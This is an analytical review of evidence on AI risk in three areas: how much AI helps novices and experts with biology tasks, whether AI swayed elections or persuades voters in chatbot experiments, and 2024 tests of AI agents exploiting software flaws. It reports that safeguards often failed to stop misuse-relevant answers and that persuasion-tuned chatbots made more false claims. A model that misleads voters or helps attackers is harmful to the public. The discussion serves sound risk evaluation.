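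The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so most answers were still wrong. The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4, and the multiple of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. The gain is large either way, but "four times as accurate" suggests more skill than a score of 17 percent does.

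The study has other weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the multiple depends on many answers from few people. Most were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason nobody would cheat, but it also gave people without AI little reason to persist with a very hard question. The internet group's 5 percent may therefore somewhat understate their ability.

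AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. The models' safeguards were less of an obstacle, since about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. In RAND's 2023 exercise, by contrast, some teams went back to their search engines after the models refused their requests.

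A third study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. They tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, some with the help of an AI reasoning model. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people hardly any result could have been. If five had AI and five did not, and each worked alone, significance would have required a difference as extreme as four successes against none, or five against one. The pilot was useful mainly for learning how to run such a study.

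*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is the simplest way to reconcile the two large studies. A correct answer from the model was enough to complete the computer-based tasks, but in the laboratory a person still had to act on it by hand over several weeks.

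The internet group also had time to catch up in the laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that success requires both a correct plan and careful handling. Over eight weeks of repeated attempts, half of the internet group and 60 percent of the AI group find a correct plan, and the handling succeeds 12 percent of the time in both groups. The overall success rates would be 6 percent and 7.2 percent. An AI that is four times as good as a search engine in a single sitting could therefore make little difference after eight weeks, and researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

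### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study may have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the AI misled them. Better models could soon eliminate the misleading advice but would do little about the lack of manual skill.

In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them, a step that people can do entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. Since only 12 completed the task, the difficulty seemed to be in the bench work.

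The notebooks showed, however, that many people had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used both the right pieces and a method that could work. The 12 successes are 41 percent of 29 but 21 percent of 56. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

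That estimate is optimistic. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have made other mistakes at the bench. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general. Better advice increases uplift only if the internet group cannot find the same answer elsewhere. Still, the reanalysis shows that part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a mistake made at a computer, which weakens the trial as evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument.

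Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models of 2026 coped better with badly written questions, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but current models still make mistakes in related work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) asked models to design complete experiments of a similar kind. The models could simulate many of the separate operations but did not reliably combine them into a working design.

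A typical failed plan looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the error. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot judge the advice they receive. The models also handled the parts better than the whole, which gives some support to the point about integration. But these are errors in reasoning rather than manual skill, and the researchers think models could catch many of them by making the checks an experienced biologist makes routinely.

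### Experts and newer models

Some critics accept the result for novices but think researchers should have studied people with training. A trained biologist already has the manual skills, can spot bad advice, and may need help with only one unfamiliar step, while an amateur would need much more help to become dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and improve far more designs than before. If this is right, experts would become more dangerous well before amateurs did, and a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late.

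The argument is a persuasive criticism of relying on novice trials alone. Novice trials are still useful, because there are far more novices than experts, and even a small chance of success matters more when many people could try. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts can make better use of AI than novices, but points out that they would still have to test its suggestions in a laboratory. An expert working alone would also lack the help of a team.

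Righetti's essay had similarly argued that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. Studying teams of experts working on new problems would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and researchers have no agreed way to measure success in novel research. These studies would also need closer supervision, since participants could discover something dangerous. Righetti wanted researchers to begin pilot studies at once.

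Anthropic has tested experts on written plans, but not on laboratory work. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus, and scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported a trial with 33 participants. Biologists working on a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

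A gain of 27 points out of 100 is much larger than the 0.88 points out of 10 that experts gained from GPT-4 in OpenAI's study. The tasks and marking differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with other signs that newer models help more with planning. Anthropic designed and reported these trials itself. No published study appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab.

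A recent example shows how little a small paper trial can settle. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described an exercise in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with the company's new model, Beam, or with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from a model that people could already use. The comparison does not show how much either model helps beyond what the internet offers. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that the study did not test laboratory skill.

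The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti recommended a new trial about every six months, partly to check whether the quicker written tests were still informative. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA. Righetti thought skilled staff were harder to find than money, since a team of four had worked on the trial for over a year.

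Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, also advised AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop. That advice is consistent with precautions like Anthropic's, even though the trial's result for AI was weak.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger or newer wet-lab trial. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running its own trial, for models more capable than Beam.

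## Elections: forecasts of AI disruption and what researchers measured

Elections take place on fixed dates, so people can check a forecast about them much sooner than a forecast about biological weapons. Before the 2024 elections, business leaders, technologists and journalists predicted that AI-made falsehoods would cause serious disruption. Misinformation researchers doubted this at the time, and afterwards they found few signs of such disruption. Since then, experiments have shown that chatbots can shift people's political opinions in conversation, and AI-made advertising has become common in American campaigns.

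### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". The ranking came from a survey of about 1,500 people in business, government, universities and civil society. It reflects how worried they were and does not estimate how many votes AI might change.

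*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collected more dramatic predictions from 2023 and 2024, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and the remark that anybody who was not worried was not paying attention. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, a review by a think tank that promotes new technologies, singles out a widely watched video called "The AI Dilemma". In it, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election" and that the side with more computing power would win the elections after it.

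AI researchers shared the concern. Simon and Altay cite a large survey in which 86 percent of them expressed significant or extreme concern about AI's role in spreading falsehoods, and 79 percent about its use to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. These researchers knew what the models could produce, but most had no particular knowledge of how voters decide.

American officials took the warnings seriously. According to PolitiFact, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and many of these laws required labels on synthetic media published close to a vote.

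### Why misinformation researchers expected little

Felix Simon studies news and communication at the University of Oxford, and Sacha Altay is a psychologist at the University of Zurich who studies misinformation. They had argued in 2023, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their view therefore didn't rest only on hindsight, but by 2025 they had a reputational stake in being right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who write a sceptical blog called AI Snake Oil, had made similar predictions.

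Simon and Altay first argue that people are hard to persuade, because most have long-standing loyalties that campaigns rarely overcome. They cite an analysis by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, and the average effect was again zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other measures.

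This is strong evidence against large effects, but not against small ones. A shift of half a percentage point is enough to decide a close race, but a simple experiment comparing people who received a campaign message with people who did not would need about 157,000 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few studies are that big, but one of an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters was, and it found small effects on turnout.

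The sceptics also argue that people who want to believe something discreditable about a politician can already find plenty of falsehoods, so new ones mostly compete with the old for the same readers' attention. This seems right for ordinary rumours, but it is less convincing for a fabricated recording released the night before a vote, which might be the only item of its kind.

Making a false story is much easier than getting people to see it. AI has reduced the cost of production almost to nothing, but according to Kapoor and Narayanan it has not made distribution any cheaper. Campaigns in the 2024 presidential race spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements to get attention. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer who became a whistleblower, disagrees in part. In *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency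 Xinhua, she argues that a propagandist can now keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's moderators. If she is right, AI makes one part of distribution easier, though a post that gets past moderators still has to reach readers.

Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan think that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with its message, and that outsiders will reject it however well made it is. A false story would then stir up existing supporters without converting opponents, though this can still matter if it makes more supporters vote or donate. Kapoor and Narayanan limit the argument to polarised countries where the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

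The argument depends most on the first of these premises. If AI made persuasion much easier, the failure of earlier methods would no longer be a good guide, and distribution would be the main remaining obstacle.

### Counting the deepfakes

After the American election, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction against the magazine WIRED's list of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video of a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Some of the 78 cases don't fit this definition, such as chatbots that gave wrong answers about elections.

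The two researchers coded each case by whether the person responsible meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated speech by a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's mistake, or a speech that a candidate had openly used AI to translate. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve their materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, and the remaining 35 were attempts at political deception.

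For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone good at Photoshop. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Their best-known example is a phone message that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it. One video on WIRED's list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

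This estimate helps show what AI added, as an internet-only group does in a study of biological weapons. Other counts are consistent with it. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by misdescribing real footage, were seven times as common in the US election as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common. In India, somebody made an opposition leader appear to predict victory for his rival by cutting the word "not" from a sentence.

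The cost comparison works well for single items but badly for large numbers of them. At $300 per item, a campaign could make all 39 deceptive items by hand for about $12,000. But a thousand versions of one item, each for a different kind of voter, would cost $300,000, and a conversation with each voter would cost far more. The study also counts each item once, however many people saw it, so a phone message to thousands of homes counts the same as an obscure post. The essay does not report how often the two coders agreed about intent, which is sometimes a matter of opinion.

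The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, found 16 AI-generated falsehoods or deepfakes that spread widely during the campaign for Britain's July 2024 election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. VICE summarised the institute's conclusion as almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. The institute did report some other damage, including confusion over whether genuine material was real.

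American reviews reached similar conclusions. According to the Social Science Research Council, many predicted threats did not appear in large volumes, and AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. The Abundance Institute collected about 42 weeks of data and found no evidence of harm to the process or the result. The institute supports new technology and so has a reason to welcome that finding, but groups without such an interest found much the same.

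Part of the explanation is that campaigns hardly used AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns. Few candidates were buying AI tools, partly because their own polls showed that voters were nervous about AI. Three companies said that campaigns would buy only if the public never found out. The 2024 elections are therefore good evidence of AI's effect that year, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for a campaign that used it heavily.

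### Effects that a count would miss

WIRED's database could include only deepfakes that had come to light, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have gaps. They point out that a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, which began earlier, has only 133 entries. But both lists would miss the same cases, such as messages in private chat groups.

Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* raises a related doubt, that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 elections may not come to light until 2027 or later. It cites the 2016 Trump campaign, which publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while spending heavily on digital advertising and working with Cambridge Analytica. This example shows that a campaign can hide its methods for a time, but it doesn't show that those methods changed any votes.

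Material that reaches millions of people is difficult to hide from journalists and political opponents, so undetected AI content in public posts and broadcasts is unlikely to have had a large effect. This reasoning does not apply to phone calls, text messages and chatbot conversations, which only the recipient sees.

Experts have also raised concerns about indirect effects. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries less about fakes fooling people than about politicians dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In the same article, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of knowledge at the University of California, Irvine, says that an advertisement can have a lasting emotional effect even on viewers who know it is synthetic.

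These objections limit the conclusions the 78-case study supports, but they do not contradict it, since Kapoor and Narayanan list the liar's dividend among the real dangers and set it aside. Neither a count of fakes nor an election result can show whether voters have stopped believing true reports. Surveys that asked the same people about genuine recordings over several years would come closer. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections, so even a measured fall in trust would not show that deepfakes had caused it.

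### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers had meanwhile begun to test the sceptics' main premise. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), recruited nearly 77,000 British adults for three experiments through Prolific, a company that pays people to join studies. Several of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The study covered 707 political issues and included comparison groups who did not have a persuasive conversation.

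Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short text by the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective training and instructions, opinions moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The study also found that tailoring arguments to each voter's personality or background made little difference, although many forecasters had expected AI to succeed that way. Training models to persuade mattered more, raising the effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions could raise it by 27 percent. The most persuasive models made a large number of factual claims but were less accurate, so a campaign that optimised its chatbot for persuasion would probably also make it say more false things.

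Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned some 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of television advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

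Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland in 2025, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, shifted opponents by around 10 points. Lin and colleagues also found a large effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The weaker result for the American presidential race is consistent with Simon and Altay's first premise. Few Americans in late 2024 had anything new to learn about Trump, whereas many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics.

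Neither team showed that anyone voted differently. A participant who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale still prefers the same candidate, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed sides. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only produces more of what campaigns already had. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and found that the AI was more persuasive.

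### Paid participants and actual voters

The main dispute about these experiments is whether they are realistic. Participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas a voter can ignore the message, close the window or change the subject. Simon and Altay's reasons for doubt include the difficulty of reaching people in a crowded media environment, which an experiment removes by supplying an attentive audience.

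A hypothetical campaign texts 100,000 opposing voters an invitation to talk to its chatbot, and 2 percent hold a proper conversation. The chatbot persuades one in ten of these to switch, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until polling day, which gains the campaign 80 votes. If all 100,000 had talked to the chatbot, as they would in an experiment, the campaign would have gained 4,000 votes without the chatbot being any more persuasive.

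In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with traditional campaign methods. Kalla had co-written the analysis that found an average effect of zero for campaign contact. In experiments with about 10,400 people, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people encountered them. After including the cost of getting people's attention, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods. However, they judged that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. These estimates test the forecasts better than the size of the effect in an experiment, because they include distribution and compare AI with what campaigns would otherwise do.

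Campaign practice has since moved closer to what the experiments tested. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that chatbots were giving voters candidates' talking points in private text messages. A Republican operative told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI agents would soon call voters and try to persuade them. Operatives have an interest in sounding advanced, and neither article reports how many voters would stay on such a call.

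Voters also consult chatbots without a campaign prompting them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Consultants on the left and the right now advise candidates on how to influence the models' answers. Campaigns don't have to persuade these voters to use a chatbot, but the experiments measured only chatbots instructed to win an argument, not those answering a question about a candidate.

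### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy under which the company rated o1-preview, listed persuasion as a category of risk alongside cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024 OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 as Medium risk for persuasion. In one test, o1's arguments ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile of those written by users of a Reddit debating forum.

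In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework covers capabilities that could cause new kinds of severe harm that are either immediate or irreversible, and OpenAI judged that persuasion needed a different approach.

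OpenAI decided that the likely harm from persuasion did not belong in a policy about catastrophes. The decision does not support the sceptics, because OpenAI did not say that its models were unpersuasive, and its own scores suggested that they were as persuasive as most people who argue online. The distinction is reasonable, since a country can reverse a bad election result but not a pandemic. But the company also gained, because a High rating for persuasion could have delayed a release.

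The timing was also unfortunate, because OpenAI stopped rating its models' ability to change opinions three months before Hackenburg and colleagues published the best evidence that chatbots could do so. OpenAI's ban on using its models for campaigning also constrains only the customers who obey it or get caught, and campaigns can use other companies' models.

### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns no longer hesitated to use AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, kept a quickly growing list of advertisements that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI.

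| Reported in | AI advertisements | Spending | Share of spending from Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Slightly lower than in September |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83 percent |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 88 percent |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that staff followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI label and looked for signs of AI in the material they were already tracking. The company AdImpact supplied spending estimates. The researchers call the result an undercount because federal law does not require a label and nobody can reliably recognise every use of AI. The October total appeared in the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

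The project had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the 2026 election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher final total from the journalism institute Poynter and described it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ratio is that large mainly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. Total advertising for the 2026 cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3 percent of it.

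The dollar figures include what sponsors paid to show the advertisements but exclude production costs. They also combine very different uses of AI. Rogelberg notes that an advertisement may have used AI only for a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage. At the other extreme, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech that Talarico had never made. More than 70 percent of the AI advertisements carried no label.

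Travis Ridout, a political scientist who specialises in advertising and co-directs the project, has concerns closer to Persily's than to the forecasts of 2024. He fears that candidates will spend their time correcting falsehoods and that voters will decide to believe nothing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggested to Axios that Paxton might have done better to simply quote Talarico's real words, because voters of both parties distrust AI.

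The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for voting rights, tested whether chatbots would help people spread election lies. According to Xinhua, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse to make images based on familiar conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes. The tests show that the safeguards had gaps, but not that the images would deceive anyone or reach many people. Kapoor and Narayanan would point out that someone could stage the same picture with a few actors and a cardboard box.

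After the vote, NPR reported that AI-made advertisements had not swayed voters. The Wesleyan figures cannot establish this, because they record what sponsors bought, not how people voted. Comparing election results in races with and without AI advertising would not help much either. Republican groups paid for most of it, so the comparison would also reflect everything else that distinguished Republican campaigns that year. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show voters, at random, either an AI advertisement or a conventional one with the same message.

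Even a firm finding of no effect would be unsurprising, since most political advertisements made without AI have little effect. It would suggest that AI had not made television advertising more powerful, and few of the sceptics' opponents would still claim that it had. In *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, the polling site FiftyPlusOne speculates from one mayoral candidate's experience that the ads' real audience is online influencers who already support the candidate, and that campaigns make them to gain attention and donations.

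### How much of the sceptics' verdict still holds

The sceptics were right about 2024. Several groups looked for AI-made falsehoods that had changed an election and found none, although their methods could not have detected an effect of half a percentage point. No later evidence gives a good reason to revise that judgement. The argument about cheap fakes still holds for single images and recordings. Better image generators do not weaken it, because poor fakes were already good enough for people who wanted to believe them.

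Simon and Altay also argued that the same factors should make people sceptical of claims that AI will upend future elections. The midterms so far are consistent with this for advertising, but the argument has become weaker for conversations with chatbots since they published it. They relied on decades of evidence that campaigns seldom change minds, nearly all of it about leaflets, canvassers and advertisements. Chatbots have now changed minds in large randomised experiments on both sides of the Atlantic, and part of the effect on political opinions has lasted for a month.

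The remaining obstacle is getting people to take part, though text messages, telephone agents and voters' own habits could reduce it. A campaign could measure the effect of offering its chatbot by making the offer to a random half of the voters on its list and comparing the two halves, including everyone who ignored the offer. American turnout records are public, so researchers could see who voted, but they would have to rely on what people told them about which candidate they chose.

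## Hacking tests of 2024: objections that results were too high and too low

Tests of hacking have an advantage over studies of elections, because a program can often check whether an attack on a practice computer worked. Specialists still objected to two such tests in the spring of 2024, arguing that one overstated AI's abilities and the other understated them. In April, four researchers at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of the software flaws they gave it, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf replied that it had probably looked up the answers. The same month, Meta reported that leading models were bad at attacking memory flaws, and two Google researchers replied that Meta had tested them under unrealistically hard conditions. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the 2024 scores don't show what AI can do now.

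### Fifteen published flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that weakens security, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Published flaws normally get a short description in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Many organisations are slow to install the repair, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied such flaws in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They rebuilt 15 vulnerable systems in isolation and connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a search engine, a command line and a code interpreter. Their agent, a program in which the model chooses and carries out its own steps, took 91 lines of code.

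When the agent had the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, which is the source of the 87 percent figure. Single attempts succeeded 40 percent of the time. Without the description, the agent correctly identified a third of the flaws but exploited only one of the 15, or 7 percent.

GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws. Two widely used security scanners also scored zero, but they were a poor baseline. The researchers could not run them on several of the flaws and acknowledged that scanners cannot exploit flaws on their own.

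Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", meaning one that weaker models lack entirely. They estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with the agent and $25 with a human expert. Open Philanthropy funded part of the work.

### Rohlf's objections

Rohlf (2024) drew on a practitioner's knowledge of exploit development in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, and named no employer. He had already criticised the group's previous paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. He also feared that such research would support a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled.

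His main objection was that the answers were online. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and all were linked from the flaws' entries in the US government's vulnerability database, so an agent with a search engine could have copied them. This is a form of contamination, in which a model scores well because it has seen the answers.

Fang and colleagues had guarded against another form of contamination, in which the model remembers flaws from its training data. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those. But a training cutoff does not stop an agent from searching the web. The agent's success rate fell from 87 to 7 percent without descriptions of the flaws, but this doesn't rule out help from the web, because a description gives the agent both the flaw's location and something to search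 for.

Giving the agent the description but no search engine would have distinguished between the two explanations. Rohlf tried this with one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. But his check was much weaker than the original experiment, since it covered only one flaw and he did not mention giving GPT-4 a command line or several attempts. Copying also cannot explain every success, since the agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for only 11.

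Rohlf also objected to the choice of flaws. Fang and colleagues had kept only those they could reproduce, all in open-source software, and he thought this favoured easy ones. Most of the 15 were common types of web flaw. If they had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 87 percent success rate would have run from about 60 to 98 percent. Because the sample was not random, that range cannot be applied to the thousands of flaws published each year.

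Outsiders could not check what the agent had done, because the researchers released neither their code nor the model's outputs. OpenAI had asked them not to publish their prompts, which they offered to share on request. Rohlf answered that attackers probably had similar tools already and that secrecy mainly hurt defenders. He had a good case, since the flaws were public and a record of the agent's searches could have resolved the main dispute.

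### Whether copying matters

Real attackers can search the web too, so an agent that finds and runs other people's exploits could still be dangerous. Arun Koshy recommended Rohlf's post to a security mailing list in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*. The discussion that followed included the argument that attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders repaired them, and that this was what mattered. Koshy replied that this was "probably an independent issue".

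If an agent that copies exploits can still be dangerous, the important question is how much uplift it gives attackers. Rohlf addressed this too, urging people to "not confuse things AI can do with things we can only do with AI", since existing tools already automate much of an attack. The $25 estimate for a human expert was based on half an hour's work at $50 an hour. At that rate, the agent's $8.80 would buy between ten and eleven minutes, so an expert who could find and run a published exploit faster than that would have been cheaper than the agent.

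Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, interviewed by Gregory (2024), saw language models more as a co-pilot for a human hacker and wondered whether the study's agent had worked without human help.

### The group's later tests

The Illinois researchers do not appear to have answered Rohlf directly, but their next study addressed contamination. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues used only flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff, withheld the descriptions from the agents and checked by hand that the agents had not searched for the flaws. One agent planned the attack and sent specialised agents to try different methods. The agents exploited 42 percent of 14 flaws within five attempts, and 18 percent of single attempts succeeded. The first version of the paper reported 53 percent of 15 flaws, according to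 IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024).

This is better evidence than the first study gave that a model could work out an attack. However, the term "zero-day" is used loosely here, since it normally means a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. All 14 flaws were already in the CVE catalogue and were new only to the model.

In March 2025 the group addressed two more of Rohlf's complaints by publishing a larger test along with its code. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web application flaws, all rated critical. The researchers spent 5 to 24 hours reproducing each one, and described the group's earlier collections as too small and too narrow. Agents using GPT-4o, a newer model, exploited up to 25 percent of the flaws with a description and 13 percent without one.

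The difference between 87 and 25 percent suggests that the first 15 flaws were unusually easy, as Rohlf had argued. The agents and the scoring also changed, so the selection of flaws may not explain the whole difference. One of the better systems often succeeded by running sqlmap, a standard program that automates a common kind of database attack. This fits Rohlf's description of GPT-4 as joining existing tools together.

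### Meta's test of memory flaws

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported on a set of security tests that Meta published alongside its Llama 3 models. Some required a model to attack a small program with a memory flaw. The simplest type was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to that space.

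The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers, which protected the test from the problem that Rohlf found in the Illinois study. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models were not likely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states", though they expected the ability to grow as models became better at programming. Meta had an interest in a reassuring result because it lets anyone download its models.

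Glazunov and Brand (2024) replied in June. They worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. They praised Meta's random programs and clear measure of success but thought the conditions were unrealistically hard. Each model saw a program's code and had to reply immediately with an input that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake, all of which human researchers do routinely.

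Their alternative, Project Naptime, gave models a code browser, a debugger (which shows what a program is doing as it runs) and Python for calculations. A model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt, and the system automatically checked whether the attack had worked. On the same buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from the 0.05 Meta had reported to a perfect 1.00, the twentyfold increase that Glazunov and Brand announced. Google competes with Meta and was promoting its own system, but the best results came from a model made by OpenAI, another rival.

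### What the tools and extra attempts added

The twentyfold figure compares one attempt without tools to at least ten attempts with them. Glazunov and Brand also published the results needed to separate the two effects. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores in their own runs:

| Test | Without tools, 1 attempt | Without tools, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
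| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory flaws | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory flaws, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

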